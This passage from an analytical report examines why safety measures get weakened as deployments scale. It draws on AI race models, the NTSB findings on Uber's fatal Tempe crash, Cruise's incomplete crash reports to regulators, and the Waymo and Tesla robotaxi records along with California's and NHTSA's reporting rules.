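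Conditions change because the people who invented a measure seldom run it at scale. Early Head Start, a US programme that sends staff to visit families with young children, did well in high-quality trials. At larger scale, visits to at-risk families involved more distractions and less time on activities with the child, and the programme was less effective where this happened. One explanation for Ontario's checklist results is similar.

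A measure can also use up something that was plentiful during the pilot. *Will It Scale?* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2024) describes an experiment in Seattle in which Uber gave some riders a $5 coupon. Those riders took more rides than others, and the extra earnings covered the discount. When Uber offered coupons to a larger group, there were too few drivers, fares and waiting times rose, and overall demand fell. A chatbot that refers distressed users to human counsellors could have the same problem, because a team that answers within a minute during the pilot may have a queue of several hours after launch. An ordinary A/B test with a small test group would miss this.

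These lists cover what can go wrong but not how often it does. In a longer treatment of the problem, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues call on researchers to estimate how much each threat matters in practice. Opower is one of the few cases with enough sites to measure the drop in effect. Safeguards that consist entirely of software should avoid some of the problems, since a warning prompt can reach a million more people without relying on staff who may be tired or badly trained. But those people may be less willing to heed it than the volunteers were.

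### Competition between developers

A safeguard that works at scale and at a reasonable cost can still slow down the developer using it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

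A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But each of the n teams already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the reduction only adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en.

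The table gives the probability of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in this model, and more competitors usually do too. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes fewer precautions as its lead over the second team shrinks. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the risks, so adding teams can sometimes make the race safer. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and enmity is moderate (μ = 5 and e = 0.5), the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the five are unlikely to all be weak.

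Applied to pilots, the model suggests that a company might keep a slow safeguard during testing and then cut it when a rival comes close to launching. The percentages depend on values of μ and e that nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which safety always slows a team down and no customer or regulator reacts to the team's choices.

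Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds, and developers who skip precautions move faster and save money but risk a setback that only they suffer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that an unsafe developer is found out and earns nothing because customers reject its product. Developers share each round's earnings in proportion to their speed, so one that doubles its speed by skipping precautions gets two-thirds instead of half against a safe rival. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, skipping precautions earns less than taking them once the chance of exposure passes 25%. This supports the enforcement explanation, since audits and incident reports would raise that chance.

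Another approach is to reduce enmity, which is how much a team loses when a rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the original race model to a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits from AI. Such a promise could lower enmity, which always reduces the risk in the original model.

Secrecy reduces the danger in the 2013 model, but not every later model supports the advice to keep teams ignorant. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if that risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is holding back.

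Some evidence suggests that people behave as the race models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Participants responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. The game was simplified and left out the lawsuits, regulators and customers that a real company has to consider. If companies behave the same way, they should be most likely to weaken safeguards when they are falling behind a competitor, even if the safeguards are cheap and the pilots went well.

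## Crash investigations of Uber and Cruise

Race models offer possible reasons for dropping a safeguard, and crash investigators can sometimes find a particular company's actual reasons. Investigators can obtain sensor logs, video and internal messages that companies rarely publish, and they can question the people involved. From this evidence they can work out what the company changed before a crash, what reasons it gave and which safeguards were still working at impact.

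Crash investigations cannot show how common such decisions are, because they only cover failures. Suppose ten companies each halve the number of operators in their test cars, and one of those cars later kills someone. Investigators will describe only that company's decision. Opinions about companies that were not investigated are hard to check. Luu, an engineer who summarised an investigation of the robotaxi company Cruise, thinks the conduct criticised in it is normal at technology companies, but that is one person's impression.

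### How Uber went from two operators to one

Uber's self-driving division tested its cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, among other places. At first each car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person.

After one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this decision. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber called the change an operational decision that let it run more test vehicles, and said a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for the person behind the wheel to do.

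The NTSB agreed that the tablet simplified the work, but noted that the operator now had to look away from the road to use it. A second person in the passenger seat could also have spotted hazards and reminded the operator to pay attention. Uber had defined that person's job mainly as note-taking, so a tablet looked like an adequate replacement, although it provided neither safeguard.

Uber also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking built into its Volvo XC90s whenever its own software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

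Uber restricted its software's emergency braking in ways meant to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator at the start of that second. If the maximum braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

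These choices made the operator's attention essential, but Uber seldom checked it. Cameras recorded the operators, and Uber said managers reviewed random samples of the video. But it also told the NTSB that these reviews were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation, and it could not document how often they took place. Uber knew before the crash that some operators were breaking the ban on phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, video reviews identified 18 who had done so, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine.

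### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, as an Uber test car approached at about 44 miles per hour. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for a second, during which the car covered about 60 feet. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, and she died at the scene.

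The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the place where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final look began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. It found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed video of her driving, although she had completed the route 73 times with the software in control.

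The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the automated system. It attributed three contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

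The NTSB did not conclude that a second operator would have prevented the crash. That person might have been looking at the laptop. But an operator would probably be less willing to watch television beside a colleague, especially since Uber encouraged operators to report each other's violations.

The evidence about Volvo's braking is more direct. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, reproduced the conditions on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

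### What Uber restored

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had brought back the second operator and made monitoring the road part of that person's job. It had also changed most of the other arrangements that the NTSB criticised.

| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
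| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off when Uber's software was driving | On |
| Uber's own emergency braking | Suppressed for one second, and no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | No suppression, and hard braking even if it could only soften the impact |
| Checks on operators | Recorded video, rarely reviewed | Camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds |
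| Safety management | Head of operations also acted as safety manager | Separate safety department |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and was still limited to it when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019. Uber therefore brought back the second operator for a very small deployment. The NTSB's account ends too early to show whether Uber would have kept two people in each car during another expansion.

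### Which explanations fit the Uber case

Uber's own reason for removing the second operator was that it wanted to run more cars. This supports the cost explanation, because a fixed number of trained operators can run twice as many cars with one in each as with two. But more cars also produce test data faster, so a manager rewarded for rapid development would have made the same choice. The NTSB's account includes no budgets or internal messages that would show how much cost and this incentive each contributed.

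The explanation that removing the safeguards was justified is weaker, although Uber had a technical reason for each change. The NTSB's description of the switch to one operator mentions no trial of whether one person would stay as attentive as two. Uber's system did conflict with Volvo's braking, but Uber fixed this within about nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo on which system should take priority. It is harder to judge whether Uber needed to suppress braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped doing so, but the cars were then driving at no more than 25 miles per hour, so this does not show that suppression was unnecessary at 45.

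Inertia may explain the missing video checks. The cameras were already in the cars, nobody seems to have decided against using them, and Uber had no safety manager whose main job was to make sure the checks happened. Uber's policy also required drug tests before employment and after crashes, but the operator in Tempe was never tested. Uber may never have carried out either measure regularly.

Arizona did little to prevent this. The state did not require companies to apply before testing cars with an operator inside. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the governor's oversight committee met only twice and decided that many other states' laws stifled innovation. Still, enforcement does not fully explain why Uber brought back the second operator. Pennsylvania's new guidelines called for a second operator, or extra training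 for a single one, only at speeds above 25 miles per hour. Uber used two people even at lower speeds, presumably because of the crash and the scrutiny that followed.

### Cruise's expansion and the October crash

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, had removed the safety driver altogether. It began a driverless ride service in San Francisco in 2021 and started charging for rides in 2022. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved its expansion to round-the-clock commercial service.

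Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, stopped in intersections and collided with a fire engine. Cruise then voluntarily agreed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to cut its fleet by 50%, which reduced the number of cars that could fail but did not change how each car behaved in an emergency. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the cut as an alternative to suspending or revoking the permit, the only formal sanctions the DMV had at the time.

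On the night of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car had classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over was a safety measure meant to keep a stopped car from creating further danger on the road, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car.

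A person behind the wheel might have kept the car still. Cruise did have staff who could help its cars remotely. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the pedestrian land on the car's hood, and another saw the car already pulling over. But Fortune (2024) reports that a later investigation could not establish exactly what the staff saw that evening.

Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A small pilot is therefore very unlikely to reveal how a car behaves after hitting a pedestrian, so developers have to test that response in simulation or on a closed course.

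### What Cruise told regulators

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account of the next few weeks, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. However, it was working for Cruise and GM, interviewed no regulators and did not assess whether the cars were safe. Smith (2024) adds in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

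By the morning of 3 October, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Engineering and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they could improve its detection of pedestrians close to or under the car. Two senior executives decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

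That day Cruise briefed the DMV and the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its employees did not mention the dragging in either meeting. They had planned to show a video and answer questions about it, but connection problems interfered, and in the NHTSA meeting an employee paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video a few hours later. In a meeting with San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies, the video played properly. Officials asked about the car's second movement, and Cruise confirmed it.

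A bad connection is a less plausible explanation for what Cruise left out of its written reports. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise omitted the dragging from the report it filed on 3 October and from the update it filed a week later. A paralegal drafted the first report, and company lawyers reviewed it. The same paralegal had the authority to decide alone whether the second needed new information. Cruise included the dragging on 3 November, after GM urged it to. These reports are a form of monitoring, and Cruise had let them become a formality by the time it had a serious crash to report.

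Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead them. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and improve its compliance, and prosecutors can still pursue the charge if it breaks the three-year agreement. A company may accept such an agreement to avoid a trial, but the admission is a reason not to treat its law firm's view of intent as settled.

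### Suspended or revoked

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, according to the order quoted by Quinn Emanuel. The order required Cruise to stop driverless testing until it had corrected the problems, and came with a list of questions to answer before the DMV would consider reinstatement. Other accounts describe the action differently. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* says the state revoked Cruise's permit, Fortune uses "rescinded", and the California State Assembly uses both "revoked" and "suspended". SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the CPUC also suspended Cruise's permits.

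The DMV based the suspension on the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise never regained permission to operate in California without a human driver. GM announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and Cruise's passenger service officially ended in February 2025. GM kept some of the technology for driver assistance in its own cars.

### Which explanations fit the Cruise case

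Cruise intended to run a driverless service from the start, so its case is less informative than Uber's about why companies remove operators, but more informative about why a company might weaken its reporting. Adding a sentence about the dragging would have taken almost no money or effort, so cost does not explain the omission.

Incentives are a better explanation. Cruise already had a meeting scheduled with the DMV for the day after the crash to discuss enlarging its San Francisco fleet. Its leaders concentrated on correcting news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision, and chose not to tell journalists about the dragging, partly to avoid another round of coverage. Their messages clearly show that Cruise worried about its public image, but not that it left the dragging out of the federal reports for the same reason.

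Some of Cruise's failures look more like inertia. The company had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it because it required too much manual work. Cruise disbanded its emergency response group the evening after the crash. Employees proposed a smaller team to keep following the case, and the chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody set up the team.

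Enforcement was weak before the crash and strong afterwards. The DMV had relied on a voluntary cut to Cruise's fleet in August because it lacked intermediate penalties, which California's 2026 rules add. After the crash, the CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 in a settlement, Transport Topics reports, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). With the $500,000 criminal fine, the total was about $2.1 million, probably a much lighter penalty than losing the right to run driverless cars in California.

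### The proposal for compulsory safety assessments

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended requiring companies that test automated cars on public roads to submit safety self-assessments to NHTSA, describing how they manage risks. Submission was voluntary, and by late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. The assessments varied widely in detail, and NHTSA published no evaluation of them. The NTSB (2019) therefore also asked NHTSA to evaluate the assessments, including how companies kept their operators attentive, and requested a response within 90 days.

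It is unclear whether NHTSA ever adopted the recommendation to make safety self-assessments compulsory. It has required crash reports since 2021, which gave it a basis for penalising Cruise, but companies file these only after a crash. If Uber had been required to submit a self-assessment and update it when its procedures changed, a regulator could have questioned its move to one operator before anyone died. Cruise's incomplete crash reports suggest that someone outside the company would also need to check a self-assessment.

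## Fleet records and permit rules for robotaxis

Investigators examined Uber and Cruise because something had gone wrong. Robotaxi companies also produce routine records, such as mileage, crash reports, staffing figures and permits. These cover ordinary operation as well as failures, so they can show when a company removed a safeguard and how its cars had performed until then. They are most useful for tracking three safeguards: the person in the car, the remote staff who took over part of that person's job, and the reports and permits regulators use to oversee the fleets.

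### How Waymo and Tesla removed the person in the car

Waymo began driving near Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. That month it published its crash record for the area, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The cars had driven 6.1 million miles since the start of 2019, nearly all with a trained operator and 65,000 without one. They had 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if its operators had not taken over, which added 29 more. Waymo estimated that none of the 47 would have caused severe injuries.

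The simulations were only as accurate as Waymo's model of how other road users would have reacted. But they let the company estimate, before it offered driverless rides to everyone, that the car would have about one contact per 130,000 miles when driving alone.

Tesla moved faster, starting its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). It tested driverless rides in December and began removing monitors from some customer rides in January 2026. Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026) reports that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 600,000 paid miles by then. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, spoke of "randomly selected paid rides" without a safety driver, but that the number of such rides was unclear.

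Tesla has to report certain crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* lists every report from July 2025 to March 2026, all involving cars with a monitor aboard. Ten of the crashes happened by the end of December. In four of those, the car hit a stationary object: a fence, a metal chain, a trailer hitch and, after a puncture, a curb. In five others, another road user ran into the car, and in one a dog did. Five more crashes happened in January, and four of them involved stationary objects.

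Dividing 600,000 miles by 10 or 15 crashes gives only a poor estimate of the crash rate, one per 40,000 to 60,000 miles. The mileage may include Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area, and it leaves out driving without a paying passenger. The crash reports also omit crashes that the monitors prevented, which Waymo had tried to estimate. Neither 600,000 miles nor Waymo's 6.1 million is enough to show much about deaths, which by the rule of three would take hundreds of millions of miles.

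### Tesla's record without monitors

Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September 2026 and had 24 reported crashes, the first in May. These figures come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla that takes its crash counts from the federal data. That is about one crash per 80,000 miles. This rate does not suggest that crashes became more frequent after the monitors left, but the estimate for the earlier period is too rough for a firm comparison.

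Motorhead sees a deterioration because Tesla's driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But Tesla's driverless mileage also grew about eightfold in the third quarter, according to *特斯拉加速切割"旧故事"，马斯克回应"FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. Crashes only tripled, from six in the second quarter to 18 in the third, so the number per mile probably fell.

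Tesla dropped another restriction as it grew. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Tesla used to stop its driverless Austin service at 11 p.m., when cameras see less well, but now offers rides day and night in all its cities. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week in October, though Waymo was driving seven times as many nationally. Race models predict that a company trying to catch up will take more risks. That could explain why Tesla ended the curfew, though its cars may also have become better at driving in the dark.

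Tesla has kept people in its cars where it lacks permission to remove them. Motorhead notes that Tesla cannot offer paid driverless rides in California, and Loynds reports that its Cybercabs, designed as driverless taxis, run under human supervision in the Philadelphia area because Tesla has no licence to operate them autonomously there. As the enforcement explanation predicts, the same company keeps or removes the same safeguard depending on local rules. The software may be less ready for some cities than for Austin, so the rules may not be the only reason. But they make keeping the safeguard less dependent on the company's judgment.

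### The case for treating the operator as temporary

Waymo and Tesla both set out to run taxis without drivers, so the operators were temporary safeguards. Waymo's later record supports its decision to remove them. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million driverless miles, found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected from human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities.

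The study has several weaknesses. Waymo employees wrote it. Serious crashes are rare enough that the 85% has a wide margin of error, and because people do not report every crash, the researchers had to estimate part of the human rate. The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk or tired and cars without automatic braking. However, the independent insurance institute's finding of 81% fewer injury crashes per mile is consistent with the study's result. The institute has also said that robotaxi companies report many minor incidents that human drivers would not, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Comparisons that include such incidents make robotaxis look worse than they are.

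To measure the effect of removing the operator, researchers would have to compare Waymo's cars with and without operators on the same streets, rather than compare them with human drivers. An alert operator might well have prevented some of the remaining crashes, but a company that had to pay an operator for every car would probably run far fewer cars. If driverless cars really have about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, and people use them instead of driving, a large driverless fleet could prevent more injuries than a small one with operators, even if the small fleet were safer per mile.

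Tesla may have the data for the missing comparison. If it really chose at random which rides had no monitor, it could compare them with the monitored rides, as in an A/B test. There were probably too few early rides to detect any but very common problems. Tesla's mileage and crash counts also don't show what performance it required before removing the monitors.

### Remote assistance as a replacement

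Driverless cars still get help from remote assistance agents, who advise a car from outside it when its software requests help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). With a safety driver in each car, it would have needed up to 3,000 people on duty.

The 70 agents replace a safety driver's help in confusing situations, but not the driver's ability to catch errors the car has missed. Waymo says they answer specific requests from the cars, which can reject their advice, and that they neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. A safety driver watches the road and can brake for a hazard the software has missed. A remote agent waiting for a request cannot do this, because a car that has not detected its mistake will not request help. The car therefore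 has to catch such errors itself.

The staffing figures are weak evidence of how often the cars need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so its agents had at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average. That would be enough time for a ten-second question on every ride or a ten-minute problem on one ride in ten.

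In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their remote staff intervene. None of them disclosed this, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office. The report supports the strict federal rules for remote assistance that Markey wants, but its figures come from the companies. They gave very different answers about the communication delay between a car and its remote staff.

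| Company | Usual one-way delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

A dash means the senator's report gives no figure. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 11 feet in 300 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay that long can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A short delay should matter less when an agent answers a question from a stationary car than when someone steers a moving one.

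Tesla's missing figures matter more because its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Motorhead counts five crashes while they were driving, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors. In July 2025, a car stopped and would not continue, and a remote driver drove it over a curb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade. These cases show that remote staff can crash a car while trying to get it out of difficulty. But crash reports leave out the occasions when remote driving went well, so they can't be used to measure how risky it is.

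Licence requirements differ too. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence. The other companies require a US licence, although Motional makes exceptions for a few staff who cannot get one because of a disability. California's 2026 rules accept foreign licences. Taxi drivers' working hours are limited, but the California State Assembly notes that the 2026 rules limit hours only for people who drive heavy trucks remotely, not for those who drive robotaxis remotely.

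### A school bus and a blackout

All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators at the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. *Advice, not control*, which Waymo published two weeks before the NTSB released its account, says that the driving system can use or reject what agents tell it. That may be true in general, but the system did not reject this mistake. One incident cannot show how often agents give bad advice or how often the cars ignore it, and Waymo has not said how many requests its agents handle.

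A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a problem with running robotaxis at scale. With traffic signals out, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the State Assembly, the mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

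A company can share one remote agent among 43 cars because few cars normally need help at the same time, but in a blackout many do. If each of the 3,000 cars had carried a safety driver, none would have had to wait for an agent, because the driver could have driven through the dark intersection or pulled over. A small trial would be unlikely to reveal this weakness, because a few agents could handle a dozen cars even if they all stopped at once.

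In 2024, California passed a law requiring companies to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials, after public safety officials in San Francisco raised concerns. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer that line within 30 seconds, with staff who know what the vehicle in question is doing. A company can meet that limit during a blackout only if it has enough staff available, though the rule sets no ratio of staff to cars. Waymo has also updated its software to better handle traffic lights that have lost power.

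### Disengagement reports

California's old reporting rules are a clear example of monitoring that stopped when a system grew. Companies testing automated cars in the state had to report each year the miles driven and every disengagement, which is when the automated system switches off because it has failed or because safety requires a person to take control. Once a company moved from a testing permit to a deployment permit, which allowed it to charge for rides, it no longer had to report disengagements for the cars it deployed. It also did not have to report crashes to California's DMV, though it still had to report them to NHTSA, and the State Assembly says the DMV received crash data anyway.

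Deployment soon involved far more driving than testing. In the year to November 2025, all companies together drove about 9 million test miles in California. Waymo, the only company with an active deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025. The DMV learned of cars stuck in traffic mainly from social media and the news.

Waymo's duty to report disengagements was part of its testing permit, so nobody at the company had to decide to stop reporting. There was some justification for tying the duty to testing. Disengagements are a poor measure of safety, since a cautious operator who takes over early makes a car look worse, and a company can improve its numbers by choosing easier roads. A driverless car also has nobody inside to take over. But these are reasons to find a better measure for deployed cars, and California did not introduce one until April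 2026.

The new rules abolished disengagement reports and replaced them with others, most of which continue after testing.

| Report to the DMV | Old rules: testing | Old rules: deployment | New rules: testing | New rules: deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | Yes | No | No | No |
| Crashes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cars stuck in a traffic lane | No | No | Yes | Yes |
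| System failures | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | No | No | Yes | No |

Companies must report how long each stuck car stood there, how they tried to move it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. These reports would have given the DMV an official record of the December blackout.

More than half of the automated-car crashes reported in California between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions, which can happen when the car in front brakes suddenly. A larger fleet has more chances to cause such crashes, yet companies have to report hard braking only while they are testing. None of the new reports appears to count ordinary requests for remote help either, although these are the nearest equivalent to a disengagement for a driverless car.

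### A staged rollout in law

Unlike its 2018 rules, California's 2026 rules require companies to test with a driver and then without one before deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Robotaxis therefore need at least 100,000 test miles before they can carry paying passengers without a driver, and heavy trucks need at least a million before they can operate commercially.

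California has made this kind of staged rollout a legal requirement. Waymo tested with safety drivers first, even though no rule set a minimum distance. Now every company that wants a driverless permit in the state must first test with safety drivers over a minimum distance. The law has therefore made safety drivers standard practice early in a deployment. They are still a temporary safeguard, but companies must now meet a state condition before removing them.

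The mileage condition is weak because 50,000 miles can reveal common faults but is far too few to reveal rare ones. Waymo had driven about 120 times that distance before the removals described above, and Tesla had driven at least 12 times that distance. The rules also require a safety case, a document that explains how the vehicle works and presents evidence on at least 14 safety topics. California's DMV must evaluate each safety case and can hire outside experts to help, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. This review goes further than the compulsory self-assessments the NTSB recommended after the Tempe crash, but it applies only in California.

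Checks continue after the first permit. A company has to apply for a modified permit if it makes any of seven kinds of change, such as operating on more days, which can require more test miles and an updated safety case. The DMV's new intermediate penalties include limits on a fleet's size, area or hours. The agency can also order a company to put a test driver or other staff back in its cars. A regulator can therefore reverse the removal of a safety driver if the cars perform worse than expected.

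The rules leave a lot to the DMV's judgment. The DMV may grant a deployment permit only if testing has satisfied it that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the State Assembly points out that the rules specify no penalty. The rules also may not last, because California's Teamsters union has promised a legal challenge and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

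Safety drivers are still normal among companies testing in California, although the biggest fleet has largely stopped using them. According to the State Assembly, 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver, six have received permits to test without one, and three have received permits to deploy without one. The small number of driverless permits may reflect unfinished technology more than strict regulation, especially since the 2026 rules are so new.

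### Federal crash reports

While California was extending its reporting rules, the federal government was narrowing the crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. A change that took effect in June 2025 let companies wait until the following month to report less serious crashes and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it also exempted many crashes that cause no more than $1,000 of damage, mainly those in which another vehicle hits the automated one.

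NHTSA weakened the measure by reducing its coverage, but it may have lost little useful information. The agency says it learned from thousands of earlier reports that minor bumps seldom lead to an investigation, and that dropping them lets it concentrate on serious crashes. Companies must still report within five days any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or leaves an automated car needing a tow. The reporting requirement has lasted through several years of rapid growth, and in May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep it for another three years. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

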